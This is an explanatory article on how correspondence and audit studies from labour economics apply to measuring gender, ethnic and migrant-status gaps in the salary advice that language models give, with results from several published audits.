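# Using labour-market audit studies to test language models' salary advice when no true wage exists

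## What an audit of salary advice compares

An audit study is a field experiment for detecting discrimination. Matched testers, alike in everything that ought to matter, seek the same job, flat or loan, and the researcher compares how they fare. Economists call the experiment a correspondence study when the researcher instead sends written applications from fictitious people. Researchers have also applied the method to language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude. In a salary-advice audit, they ask a model for pay advice in matched prompts that differ only in a group signal, which is the name, pronoun or statement that tells the model which group a person belongs to.

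In a prompt from *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2024), a recent graduate with two years of relevant internships is about to join Google in the San Francisco Bay Area as a Program Manager II and asks what salary to open with. Two versions of the prompt differ only in the graduate's pronouns, "she/her" or "he/his", and the audit compares the salaries the model suggests for each. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, the median answer to the "he" prompts was $5,000 higher than the median answer to the "she" prompts, though the means differed by only $809.

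A language model is a program that writes an answer one word at a time, predicting each word from the text so far. It learns to do this from a very large body of text. Most systems choose among the likely words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce $100,000 now and $110,000 a minute later. Each answer is called a draw, and a setting called temperature controls how random the word choices are. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) took 30 draws for every combination of persona, seniority and professional field, and raised the temperature from 0.1 to 0.6 to get more varied salaries.

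The prompts come from a prompt template, a fixed wording with slots for whatever the researcher wants to vary. Geiger and colleagues used a template with slots for pronouns, university and degree subject, in two versions, one in a candidate's voice and one in a hiring manager's. Four pronoun conditions, 50 universities, 19 subjects and two voices make 7,600 distinct prompts, and they gave each prompt to each model 13 times.

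### Why people ask a model about pay

OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* (2026) estimates that US users sent ChatGPT nearly 3 million messages a day about wages and earnings in January and February 2026. Many have nothing to do with negotiation. About 26% are pay calculations, such as turning an hourly wage into a yearly one, while 18.5% concern a specific role and 11% a specific role at a particular company. OpenAI's categories do not single out users who want a figure to open a negotiation with, so their number is unclear. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many people want advice rather than information. In a sample of a million conversations from March and April, roughly 6% were requests for guidance on what to do in one's own life, and 26% of those concerned work and career.

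Job seekers have clear reasons to ask a chatbot about salary. Despite recent pay-transparency laws, about 42% of US job postings still carried no salary information from the employer in September 2024, and asking a colleague can be awkward or risky. Geiger and colleagues, several of whom were recent graduates looking for work, add that a job seeker struggles to find out her market value and even more to judge how hard she can negotiate. A chatbot gives her an exact number that seems to take all her circumstances into account, but she has little means of checking it. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) points out that she also cannot see what the same model would have told an otherwise identical man.

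### The twin as benchmark

An audit of salary advice compares two potential outcomes for one case, the answer a graduate would get as a woman and the answer the same graduate would get as a man. *Audits as Evidence* (Kline and Walters, 2019) defines discrimination by employers in the same way. An employer discriminates if its reply to a given application would change depending on whether the applicant's name was distinctively white or distinctively black.

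An employer sees an application under only one name, so the researcher sends a matched application under the other name to estimate how the employer would have replied. A model can be given the very same case under both signals in separate sessions, but its answers also vary by chance. Suppose three answers to the "she" prompt are $95,000, $100,000 and $105,000, and three to the "he" prompt are $100,000, $105,000 and $110,000. The average is $5,000 higher for him, yet a researcher who took one answer to each prompt could get $105,000 for her and $100,000 for him. Employers' replies also vary, with things like the time available for reading applications, so Kline and Walters define an employer as discriminating if its callback rate over a very large number of applications would differ between the groups. The equivalent for a model is a difference between its average answers over very many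 sessions.

A(he) and A(she) denote those averages in a given case. The group gap is the mean of A(he) − A(she) across all cases in the study.

This definition leaves open what the signal consists of. An estimand is the exact quantity a study tries to measure, and two audits can both report a "gender gap" while measuring different things. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries from résumés in matched female and male versions. The versions differed in name, honorific and pronouns, and also in stereotyped descriptive wording, such as "empathetic" for a woman and "decisive" for a man. The male versions received estimates 0.98% to 2.82% higher on average. The team then held the wording constant in a subset of résumés. Where name, honorific and pronouns still had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three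 fifths of the gap. The combined effect of all these differences is therefore a separate estimand from the effect of name, honorific and pronouns alone.

More data reduce sampling noise, but they cannot repair a failed identification assumption, which is a condition that must hold for a sample of any size to reveal the estimand. Every matched comparison requires at least two such assumptions. The group signal must change nothing else that bears on the answer, and the answer to one prompt must not depend on the signals in the others. Kline and Walters have to make the second assumption when several applications go to the same employer. It is close to guaranteed for a model queried in fresh sessions, but it could fail in a chat product that carried its memory of the woman's conversation into the man's.

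Neither assumption involves a correct answer. Researchers who run correspondence studies don't know whom the employer should have called back. They compare how the employer treats matched applicants. An employer who ignores two excellent applicants has treated them alike, as has one who invites two hopeless ones. It is therefore a mistake, though a common one, to think that the method can't test salary advice because such advice has no right answer. Geiger and colleagues rightly say that their task differs from most audits of AI systems, which score answers against known correct ones, but labour economists would not find the lack of a correct answer unusual.

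Neumark (2018) recounts in *Experimental Research on Labor Market Discrimination* that earlier studies compared the wages of two groups, adjusted for schooling, experience and similar factors, and attributed the remaining difference to discrimination. Critics could always reply that this difference reflected some productive trait missing from the data. Economists turned to fictitious twins to address this objection, since researchers invent them and can make them equal on paper. However, an application or prompt always leaves out some facts relevant to pay or productivity, called unobserved characteristics, and the recipient may fill them in differently for a woman and a man.

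Economists distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Taste-based discrimination means treating a group worse even when its members are perceived as equally productive. In Gary Becker's 1957 model, an employer who dislikes employing black workers behaves as if each of them cost something on top of the wage. Statistical discrimination means treating a person according to the believed average or spread of their group, and it requires no dislike. Neumark, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012), uses a wage offer to show that a matched pair measures the sum of the two. Suppose an employer offers a man $60,000 and a matched woman $55,000, with $2,000 of the difference due to distaste and $3,000 to a belief that women leave sooner. The researcher finds the $5,000 difference but cannot divide it using the pair alone.

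The distinction between taste-based and statistical discrimination is less pressing for employers because, as Kline and Walters note, both are illegal in the United States. A model hires nobody and pays no wages, so its advice has no obvious counterpart to distaste in Becker's sense, but the model can fill gaps in its information about a person with group averages. Born and colleagues consider such advice statistical discrimination when the person has revealed no preferences of their own, even if the averages are accurate.

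### Three separate questions

In the larger of their two experiments, Born and colleagues asked four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, for salary targets. The models recommended an average of $5,820 more for candidates with male names than for otherwise equivalent candidates with female names. Readers might draw three conclusions from this gap, each of which needs its own evidence: that the models treat men and women differently, that they should not, and that women lose out as a result.

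Comparing the advice given to otherwise identical men and women is enough to show whether a model treats them differently. All four models favoured men, by amounts ranging from $1,594 (Llama 3.3 70B) to $15,915 (Claude Sonnet 4.6). That finding would hold whatever salary the candidates should have asked for.

Whether a difference in salary advice is unjustified depends on which factors may legitimately change the answer. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) describes discrimination as different treatment of ostensibly equal people because of their observable identity, and adds that one often has to specify in what ways they must be equal. Geiger and colleagues applied different rules to different attributes in their experiment. They assumed that pronouns should not change the recommended salary, and tested for any departure. For university and degree subject,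 which employers generally regard as fair grounds for distinguishing candidates, they measured the size of the effect without presuming it was wrong. Under these rules, a $5,000 difference between two pronouns is unjustified, but the same difference between two universities is not necessarily so. Comparing the advice given to twins is enough for anyone who accepts that gender must never change the number, but anyone who thinks advice should fit the conditions under which men and women actually bargain also needs a measure of good advice that does not come from the models' own answers.

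Determining who is worse off requires an outside standard. In the graduate example, the advice is to ask for $100,000 if the candidate is a woman and $105,000 if the candidate is a man. The best ask is the opening request that would serve this candidate best. If it is $105,000, the woman's advice may cost her money. If it is $100,000, the man's advice is worse, and he risks losing the job by asking for too much. If it is $120,000, both have been advised to ask for too little. The gap between the groups is $5,000 in all three cases. Any effect on careers also depends on whether users follow the advice, as Born and colleagues acknowledge, but they did not observe what users did.

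### Why an opening ask has no answer key

Some questions about pay have a correct answer. OpenAI asked its model GPT-5.4 for the 2024 mean US wage in detailed occupations, told it to use an official source and compared its estimates with government statistics. The average error was $101, and 99.8% of the estimates fell within 10% of the official figure. The test did not cover pay at particular firms, bonuses or the premium for experience, which are harder to look up but are still facts about what people earn.

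An opening ask, the salary a candidate first requests in a negotiation, depends on market pay, the employer's limit, and the candidate's appetite for risk. Statistics can estimate market pay at least roughly. The employer's limit is the most that this firm would pay this candidate, and the firm has good reason to keep it private. Geiger and colleagues similarly say that the advice is largely about how aggressive to be, not just about what a candidate is worth.

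An invented example shows how much appetite for risk can matter. Suppose two women with the same qualifications are negotiating with the same employer in the same market. A request for $100,000 has a 95% chance of success, a request for $115,000 has an 80% chance, and a refusal ends the talks. (Real employers often make a counter-offer, which lowers the stakes without removing them.) The first woman can stay in a job that pays $80,000. She gets $99,000 on average from the lower request and $108,000 from the higher one, so she should probably ask for the higher salary. The second has only $20,000 to fall back on. She gets $96,000 on average from either request, so she should ask for the lower salary if she dislikes risk at all.

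Waiting for the outcome does not help much either. Someone who asks for $100,000 and gets it never learns whether the employer would have accepted $110,000, because the negotiation happened only once, with one request.

The models' answers support the view that salary advice involves more than market pay. Geiger and colleagues described the same hire to GPT-4 Turbo once in the candidate's voice and once in the hiring manager's, and the opening salaries it recommended differed by $22,907 on average. The two figures cannot both be correct estimates of one market wage, but both may be sensible opening positions for two sides that expect to meet somewhere in the middle. Geiger and colleagues also note that women often face discrimination when they bargain hard, so even otherwise identical men and women might do best to ask for different salaries.

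The lack of a true wage weakens some parts of an audit's design more than others, so this section takes them one at a time. It starts with the matched comparison, which economists built to study employers and researchers have since applied to models. It then covers the group signal, the facts left unsaid, the outcome, and the sample, whether of employers or of models, prompts and draws. The standard of correctness comes last because a researcher can measure a group gap without one.

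## How correspondence studies measure discrimination by employers

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, start from the observation that employers know more about workers than surveys record. A manager who sets someone's pay has usually interviewed that person, read the references and seen some of the work, while a researcher with a labour-force survey has little more than schooling, age and job title. Two workers who look alike to the researcher may therefore look quite different to the person hiring them, and a wage regression cannot separate discrimination from such differences. Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert (2021), in *The State of Hiring Discrimination*, give personal motivation and a wide professional network as examples of what the data leave out.

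Sometimes a change in an employer's own practice allows a better comparison. Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse compared how women fared before and after orchestras introduced blind auditions. Such cases are hard to find, so other researchers set up their own comparisons.

### Why paper applicants replaced live testers

In a live audit, the researcher hires pairs of testers with similar résumés, for example one black and one white, and sends both members of each pair to interview for the same job. Researchers have matched testers on height, weight, age, dialect, dress and hairstyle, and trained them for several days to interview in the same way. The main advantage of a live audit is that a tester can receive an actual job offer.

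Two testers still differ in many ways after a few days of training. Neumark and Rich (2016) point out in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* that matching can make this worse, because when two candidates are alike in nearly everything, a small remaining difference can decide who gets the job. Testers also know what the study is for. In a well-known 1991 audit, Turner and colleagues began the training with an introduction to employment discrimination. A tester who expects rejection may unintentionally interview a little worse, and he has less to lose than a real applicant because he does not want the job. Economists call such distortions experimenter effects. Live audits are also expensive, so researchers could afford only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair could determine the whole result.

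Written applications avoid most of these problems. Researchers can send the same résumé under a black name one week and a white name the next, and there is no tester whose expectations might influence how the employer reacts. Applications are also cheap enough to send by the thousand. Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke used them in Britain in 1970 to compare immigrant with white British applicants, giving half the applications in each group better educational qualifications. But Lippens and colleagues credit Bertrand and Mullainathan with making written applications the standard method.

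### The procedure step by step

Bertrand and Mullainathan began by choosing vacancies from the Sunday job advertisements in *The Boston Globe* and *The Chicago Tribune*. They looked for sales, administrative support, clerical and customer service positions, and dropped any that asked applicants to phone or appear in person. They did this from July 2001 to January 2002 in Boston and from July 2001 to May 2002 in Chicago.

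The researchers took real résumés from two job-search websites, all more than six months old, and removed the names and contact details. They used Boston résumés as templates for Chicago and vice versa, swapping in local schools and employers, so that the fictitious applicants would not resemble actual job seekers too closely. They sorted the templates into higher and lower quality, then widened the difference by adding details such as a certificate, a foreign language or an honour to the better ones. They never added all of these at once, because an overqualified applicant might put employers off.

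The team used first names to signal race. From Massachusetts birth certificates for 1974 to 1979, they identified names that were much more common among one race than the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago, 30 for each name, which race they associated with it. Maurice and Jerome failed this test because many people did not associate them with black people, even though the names were distinctively black in the birth records.

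For a typical advertisement, the team picked four suitable résumés, two of higher and two of lower quality, and randomly gave one résumé in each pair a black name and the other a white name. No two résumés are equally appealing, but the random draw makes the more appealing one as likely to carry a white name as a black one, so over many advertisements these differences cancel out and the comparison is fair.

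The researchers faxed most of the applications. Each combination of race, sex, city and résumé quality had its own voice mailbox, with a greeting recorded by someone of that race and sex, so the researchers could trace an employer's message to one application. The postal addresses were invented, so any reply by post would have been lost, but several personnel managers told the team that employers hardly ever invite people to interview by letter.

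The last step is to subtract one group's callback rate from the other's. Of 4,870 résumés, half had white names and half had black names. Employers called back 9.65% of the white-named applicants (about one in 10) and 6.45% of the black-named ones (about one in 15). The difference is 3.2 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in ten thousand experiments. An extra year of experience raised the callback rate by about 0.4 points, so a white name raised it by about as much as eight more years of experience.

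The researchers varied résumé quality to see whether better credentials help both groups equally. The callback rate for applicants with white names rose from 8.5% for lower-quality résumés to 10.8% for higher-quality ones. For applicants with black names it rose only from 6.2% to 6.7%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

This second result is less secure than the first. When Bertrand and Mullainathan ranked résumés by the callbacks predicted from each résumé's contents, instead of by their own judgement, good credentials clearly helped black applicants too, raising their callback rate from 5.4% to 8.6%. White applicants still gained more, from 7.2% to 13.6%. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, suggest that the effect of credentials depends on the kind of job. They sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates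 to 9,220 advertisements in 2016 and 2017, and assigned credentials at random. An internship in sales and client work narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by 4.1 points in jobs where employers can screen on verifiable criteria such as tests and certificates. It did not narrow the gap in jobs that call for more subjective judgement.

### Reading the outcomes of matched pairs

An audit with one white and one black applicant can end in four ways: both get the job, neither does, only the white applicant does, or only the black applicant does. *Detecting Discrimination* (Heckman, 1998) reprinted the results of three live audits, sorted by these four outcomes. The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, ran the audits in Chicago and Washington, and another team followed its methods in Denver.

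| City | Audits | Both got the job | Neither did | Only the white tester | Only the black tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 197 | 11.2% | 74.6% | 9.6% | 4.5% |
| Washington | 241 | 16.6% | 58.5% | 19.1% | 5.8% |
| Denver | 145 | 15.8% | 71.1% | 4.8% | 8.3% |

The group gap is the difference between the last two columns, because the first two outcomes cancel when one subtracts the black success rate from the white one. The gap is 5.1 points in Chicago and 13.3 in Washington. If race made no difference, the audits in which only one tester succeeded should split about evenly, like coin tosses. In Washington the white tester succeeded in 46 of these audits and the black tester in 14, a split that a fair coin would almost never produce. In Chicago the split was 19 to 9, and a fair coin would produce one at least that uneven about 9% of the time. Both calculations treat every audit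 as a separate toss, which can overstate the evidence because the same five pairs of testers carried out all the audits in each city.

A single pair of testers can greatly affect an audit study's results. In Denver, only the black tester got the job in 12 audits, and one of the five pairs accounted for 10 of them. In the other four pairs, only the white tester got the job in 7 audits, and only the black tester did in 2.

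Heckman wrote that "only a zealot" could see pervasive discrimination in the data from Chicago and Denver. He added the first two outcomes together and found that employers had treated the two testers alike in about 86% of audits. The remaining audits showed at most a slight preference for white applicants, and in some pairs the employer favoured the black tester.

His percentages are right, but in most cases of equal treatment the employer hired neither tester. An employer who had already filled the job, or who disliked both résumés, did not have to choose between the testers. In Washington, 100 audits led to at least one job offer. Only the white tester got an offer in 46 of these, only the black tester in 14, and both in 40. Bertrand and Mullainathan's data are similar. Employers treated the races equally in 88% of advertisements, but this includes the 83% in which they called nobody.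 They favoured white applicants in 8.4% and black applicants in 3.5%.

The disagreement is partly about what "pervasive" means. Heckman looks at how often employers treat two applicants differently, which is not very often. An applicant wants to know how much her race lowers her chances. In Washington, a black tester had a 22% chance of getting the job, compared with 36% for a white tester. When few applicants of any race succeed, a small share of unequal encounters can add up to a large difference in their chances. We can't tell from either figure whether many employers discriminate a little or a few discriminate a lot.

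### When a single job discriminates

Kline and Walters define discrimination separately for each job. Under their definition, an employer discriminates in filling a job when the job's long-run callback rates for white-named and black-named applications, p(w) and p(b), differ. The definition covers a preference in either direction, whatever the motive.

Nobody observes these two rates, because a researcher can send only a few applications before the employer becomes suspicious. Suppose a job has a p(w) of 30% and a p(b) of 20%, and receives two applications of each kind. The chance that the employer calls nobody is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 31%. This job discriminates by definition, yet nearly a third of the time it would appear in Heckman's table among the cases of equal treatment. Kline and Walters think many such jobs exist in real audits. From Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, they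 calculate that at least half of the jobs where one, two or three of four applicants were called back discriminated by race. For jobs where nobody was called back, the lower bound is only 5%, but the true share could be much higher.

A suspicious pattern at one job is weak evidence of discrimination, but results from other jobs can strengthen it. Suppose an employer calls back both white applicants and neither black one. There are six ways to choose two applicants from four, so an employer who ignores race and calls back two would produce this pattern one time in six. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, 34% of the jobs with two callbacks showed this pattern, and at most 56% of all jobs with two callbacks were free of discrimination. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an employer with this pattern does not discriminate is at most 1/6 × 0.56 / 0.34, or about 27%. That is low enough to justify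 an investigation but too high to conclude that the employer discriminates. Kline and Walters estimate that sending ten applications to each job would let a regulator detect 7% to 10% of the jobs where employers discriminate, while wrongly accusing fewer than 0.2% of the others.

All of this assumes that employers judge each application separately. An employer who calls the first qualified applicant and discards the other applications would violate this assumption, because whether the second applicant gets a call would depend on who applied first. Kline and Walters tested for such dependence and found that the assumption fits the data well.

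### Large firms, and what the pooled studies add

Another way to get more evidence about an employer is to apply to many of its branches. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) did this in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* with 108 companies from the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms. They aimed for 125 entry-level vacancies at each company, each in a different county, and eight applications to each vacancy. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a black name and one with a white name, a day or two apart. In all, they sent about 84,000 applications.

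Companies contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names within 30 days and 23.0% of those with black names. The gap of about 2 points is smaller than Bertrand and Mullainathan's. It is also much smaller in proportion, because these firms contacted a much larger share of applicants of both races.

Most firms mildly preferred white names, and a few strongly preferred them. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against black applicants, using a rule that keeps the expected share of false accusations below 5%. Heckman was therefore right to doubt that most employers discriminate heavily, but he had not looked for the concentrated discrimination that still deprived black applicants of opportunities.

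The average is even less informative for sex. Companies contacted men and women equally often overall, but the gap between the sexes varied more from firm to firm than the gap between the races. Clothing shops tended to favour women, and some wholesalers favoured men. An average gap of zero can therefore result from large gaps in opposite directions, which a researcher who reports only the mean will miss. Researchers who audit language models run the same risk if they average over occupations.

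The wider literature on sex has similar findings. Park and Oh (2025), in *Getting a Foot in the Door*, pooled 37 American audits from 1990 to 2022, with 243,202 applications, and found no significant gender gap overall but considerable variation by type of occupation. IZA World of Labor's *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups*, an overview of research from many countries, reports that employers tend to prefer men for male-dominated jobs, such as truck driving, and women for female-dominated jobs, such as nursing. On average, though, ethnic minorities receive 29% fewer positive replies than the majority, older applicants 34% fewer, and applicants with disabilities 41% fewer.

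In the newest meta-analysis, *Different Market, Same Treatment?*, Devos, Lippens and colleagues (2026) combined 2,928 results from correspondence studies of hiring and renting that appeared between 2000 and 2024. For each result, they divided the minority's rate of positive replies by the majority's, which for Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment would give 6.45/9.65, or 0.67. They found that racial and ethnic discrimination was about 15% stronger in hiring than in renting, but found no significant difference between the two markets in sex discrimination.

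However, the size of the racial difference is uncertain. Less precise studies reported larger racial gaps, as one would expect if small studies that find little or no gap tend to stay unpublished. After correcting for this, Devos and colleagues estimate the difference between hiring and renting at 7%. They suggest that prejudice plays a larger part in hiring than in renting because an employer has to deal with the person every day. This explanation is plausible, but response rates alone cannot confirm it.

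*The cyclicality of hiring discrimination* (Lippens, 2025) reanalysed 283 correspondence studies, covering about 1.4 million applications, and found that discrimination generally rises with unemployment. An employer with many applicants loses little by rejecting some for discriminatory reasons. The pattern is consistent for ethnic minorities in Western Europe and for older workers, but Lippens found no sign of it for race or gender in North America. Audits run in a recession and in a boom may therefore produce different results even if employers' attitudes have not changed.

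### What callbacks do not show

A callback is only an invitation to the next stage of hiring. Bertrand and Mullainathan call this outcome crude and say they cannot convert it into a gap in hiring or earnings. They reasonably expect fewer interviews to mean fewer offers, and Kline and colleagues cite research in which unequal callbacks predicted later hiring decisions. Even so, an employer could interview men and women at equal rates and then reject more women. Audits also miss jobs that people find through friends and former colleagues.

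Audits study hiring rather than the wages that the older regressions studied, and this is their most important omission for anyone who wants to apply the method to salaries. Neumark and Rich ask why an employer who dislikes a group would refuse to hire its members when he could hire them for less. One answer is that minimum wages and equal-pay laws prevent him from paying them less, so he discriminates in hiring instead. Where employers do have some freedom over pay, they may call back two groups at equal rates but offer them different salaries. Born and colleagues found that models recommend higher salary targets for men, which does not conflict with the absence of an average gender gap in callbacks because the two kinds of experiment measure different outcomes.

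A further objection, made by Heckman, is that researchers send applications to all sorts of firms and average the results, so an audit measures discrimination by the average firm, while the marginal firm determines how much discrimination the market imposes. In Becker's model, black workers take jobs with the least prejudiced employers first. Their wage depends on the marginal firm, which is the most prejudiced employer that must hire some of them for all to have work. Firms with stronger prejudices hire none and have no effect on that wage.

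In a town with ten employers, four of whom never hire black workers, an audit would find a large gap in how employers treat black and white applicants. But if the other six have enough vacancies for every black worker and pay as well as the four, black workers might earn the same as white workers.

The objection is sound as far as wages go, and the concentration of discrimination that Kline and colleagues found gives it empirical support. But it assumes that workers can easily find the fair employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan's calculation that a black applicant needs about 15 applications for one callback assumes instead that applicants cannot tell in advance which firms will treat them well. If they cannot, wasted applications could set them back, because the team found only a limited number of new openings each week. Kline and colleagues add that workers lose pay by avoiding biased firms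 if those firms pay the most. An audit measures how employers treat an applicant who applies widely, and other data are needed to work out what she loses over a career.

### The assumptions behind the design

A correspondence study simply subtracts one group's callback rate from another's, so the validity of its result depends almost entirely on whether the two rates are comparable and measure what the researcher thinks they measure.

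1. Chance alone decides which application carries which group signal. The researcher controls this step, and can check it afterwards by comparing the contents of the two sets of résumés.

2. Employers notice the signal and learn from it only which group the applicant belongs to. Some will not read the name, which makes the measured gap too small, and a name may suggest social class as well as race.

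3. Employers believe that the applicant exists. Kline and colleagues take their high contact rate as a sign that employers found the fictitious applicants plausible.

4. The reply to one application does not depend on the group signals in the others. Braun and colleagues tested for such interference among applications to the same advertisement and found none.

5. Employers expect the same of both groups, on average, in everything the application leaves out. If they do not, the gap still measures unequal treatment, but it includes statistical discrimination as well as taste. Because a callback is a yes-or-no outcome, the spread of these unobserved characteristics must also be equal, unless the researcher applies a correction such as Neumark's.

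6. The outcome is something that applicants want more of. Nobody has to know who deserved the interview in order to say that the person who was passed over came off worse, because a callback costs the applicant nothing and she can always decline. A higher opening ask has no such guarantee, since it may bring more money or lose the offer.

7. The vacancies, résumés and dates in the study resemble those the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. Braun and colleagues found that employers called black men back 5.1 points less often than white men for management jobs, but only 1.7 points less often for office and administrative support, so an audit confined to either kind of job would give a misleading picture of the other.

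## What audits of language models' salary advice have done and found

Some of the earliest experiments on models and pay put the model in the employer's role. Nghiem and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026), had models make simulated hiring decisions and recommend salaries for candidates whose first names strongly suggest a race and a sex. Across 40 occupations, the models were most likely to hire candidates with white female-sounding names. Recommended salaries differed by up to 5% between groups with identical qualifications.

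Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) examined both hiring and pay in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*. The work began as a 2024 master's thesis, so its seven models are long superseded: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini, a Mistral model and three sizes of Llama 2. To 120 real, anonymous résumés, five from each industry, the team added either a popular male or female name or a gender-neutral name followed by pronouns. In separate queries, they told the model it was a hiring manager and asked how qualified the candidate was, whether it would hire them, and what total yearly pay it would offer.

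Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, and nearly all of them rated women as better qualified. Yet all but two of the seven, GPT-4 and Gemini, offered women less money on average. The pay gap was mostly small, under 3 cents on the dollar across all industries. The widest was 11 cents, from the Mistral model in consulting, under a prompt to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion. A correspondence study of employers would have recorded only the invitations, so a researcher using one would have concluded that the models favoured women.

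### One hire, seen from both sides

Salinas and colleagues (2024) had asked GPT-4 for an opening salary offer only as the employer. Geiger and colleagues built on that work by asking models for advice as both the employer and the candidate. On 29 and 30 June 2024, they sent 98,800 prompts to each of four versions of ChatGPT, all since superseded. The 395,200 queries cost $107.60, less than training one pair of live testers would cost.

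The table gives differences between average recommendations. A negative number in the second or third column means that the model recommended more for "she".

| Version | "He" minus "she", candidate asks | "He" minus "she", employer asks | Candidate's figure minus employer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | $847 | $331 | $4,321 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | $783 | −$339 | $13,369 |
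| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | $1,324 | $132 | $22,907 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | $809 | −$551 | $22,357 |

When the candidate asked, all four versions recommended more for "he", by an average of $941, or about 1% of the salary. When the employer asked, the gaps were smaller and went both ways. The team counted none of these as significant, because they had set a very strict threshold to account for the many comparisons they were making. The two gaps in favour of "she" would have passed the usual 5% threshold, even after a correction for the number of pronoun comparisons. The employer's prompts produced no large gap, but the results don't prove that the models treated "he" and "she" alike.

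The gap may have shrunk when the manager asked because that prompt signalled gender more faintly. The candidate stated her pronouns in a separate sentence, while the manager just wrote "She has a bachelor's degree". The results therefore don't establish that the models held women back only when women asked for themselves.

Voice and model version both affected the advice far more than pronoun did. The gap between the two voices ranged from about $4,000 with the oldest version to almost $23,000 with GPT-4 Turbo, and this variation troubled Geiger and colleagues more than the gap itself.

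Users did not always choose their version. At the time, someone with a free account could ask GPT-4o about ten questions in three hours before ChatGPT switched to the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5. In the candidate's voice, that version recommended $30,426 less on average, which is nearly 38 times the gap between "he" and "she" in GPT-4o's answers. (The team gives smaller differences between versions in the text of the article than in its tables, but the tables agree with the medians reported for each model.)

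The degree subject had a large effect too. Compared with a prompt that named no subject, a computer science degree raised the recommended salary by $5,991 on average across the four versions, and a history degree lowered it by $12,558. The versions agreed on the general order of the subjects but not on the amounts. A literature degree, for example, lowered the recommendation by $20,502 with GPT-4 Turbo and by $10,218 with GPT-4o. Part of the differences between subjects may come from the job, which changes with the degree because the template says that the project requires expertise in whatever the graduate studied.

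Universities had smaller effects, ranging from $7,100 above the baseline for Harvard to $4,465 below it for the University of Phoenix's online programme. Employers may legitimately care where someone studied, but a university can also indicate ethnicity. The June 2023 version recommended between $2,885 and $4,701 less for graduates of three tribal colleges, which mainly serve Native Americans, than when the prompt named no university. With GPT-4 Turbo, naming any of these colleges changed the recommendation by less than $300 in either direction. A researcher who treated the university as a neutral qualification would have overlooked the disadvantage in the older version.

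### Matters of fact and matters of concern

Geiger and colleagues distinguish audits that try to settle "matters of fact", such as whether ChatGPT is biased in general, from audits that raise "matters of concern", and they place their own in the second group. In their slides on the study, they propose asking instead how people might use such a system in a particular setting and how that use would affect the different people involved.

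They have practical reasons for this. They tested one scenario, a graduate joining Google, and say that small changes in the wording might have changed all of their results, so they would not have declared the models fair even if they had found no gap. They compare their work to research on how alcohol or exercise affects life expectancy rather than to a clinical trial that certifies a drug as safe. They also describe the study as obsolete in one sense after a month, because OpenAI releases new models so often.

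The distinction is useful, but it can make the findings sound more tentative than they are. The 98,800 queries are enough to establish that GPT-4o gave higher average answers to the "he" version of this prompt in June 2024. It is still unclear how far the result extends to other prompts and later models, and whether a difference of 1% matters. The team concludes that anyone who wants to rely on a model for this kind of advice should assume it is biased until they have run a similar audit with their own prompts and for the people they serve. That is a reasonable rule for a company building a negotiation coach, but it is of little use to a job seeker, who can't realistically run thousands of queries before an interview.

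### Other groups and other companies' models

Sorokovikova and colleagues extended the method to models other than OpenAI's and to traits other than gender. In their prompt, a user applying for a job as a junior or senior specialist in Denver in 2024 asks what yearly base salary to request as an opening offer. The job is in business administration, engineering, law, medicine or social sciences. They chose Denver over San Francisco because its employers are more varied and big technology firms raise salaries less there. The user doesn't mention education or experience, and states their identity in one short sentence, such as "I am a female" or "I am a refugee".

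The paper lists five models but reports salary results for only four: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B. It used the fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, in a side test of scoring methods. Newer models have since replaced all five. The main experiment sampled 30 answers for each combination, or about 3,000 per model.

The team compared every pair of personas within three categories: one pair of sexes, six pairs among four ethnic groups (Asian, black, Hispanic and white), and three pairs among expatriates, migrants and refugees. Ten pairs, five fields and two levels of seniority make 100 comparisons per model. Across the four models, 111 of the 400 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. The count per model ranged from 21 for GPT-4o Mini to 34 for Mixtral.

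If the team used the usual 5% threshold, chance would have produced about 20 significant differences in the 400 comparisons, so most of the 111 are probably real. But only 40 of the comparisons were between a man and a woman, so the total does not measure gender bias. It also does not show how large the differences were, because a gap of $2,000 and a gap of $50,000 each count once. The paper's charts show that women often received substantially lower salary figures than men. Figures were also lower for people of colour and Hispanic people, while expatriates tended to get higher figures and refugees lower ones.

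The team then combined the personas with the highest averages into a "male Asian expatriate" and those with the lowest into a "female Hispanic refugee", and collected new answers for both. The male persona received significantly higher recommendations in 35 of 40 comparisons. Because the answers were new, chance variation in the first round cannot explain this result, but it covers only the two extremes and so reveals little about typical users. The team concedes that few people would mention all three attributes in one question, but is more concerned about assistants with a memory, which could assemble the same description from months of conversation.

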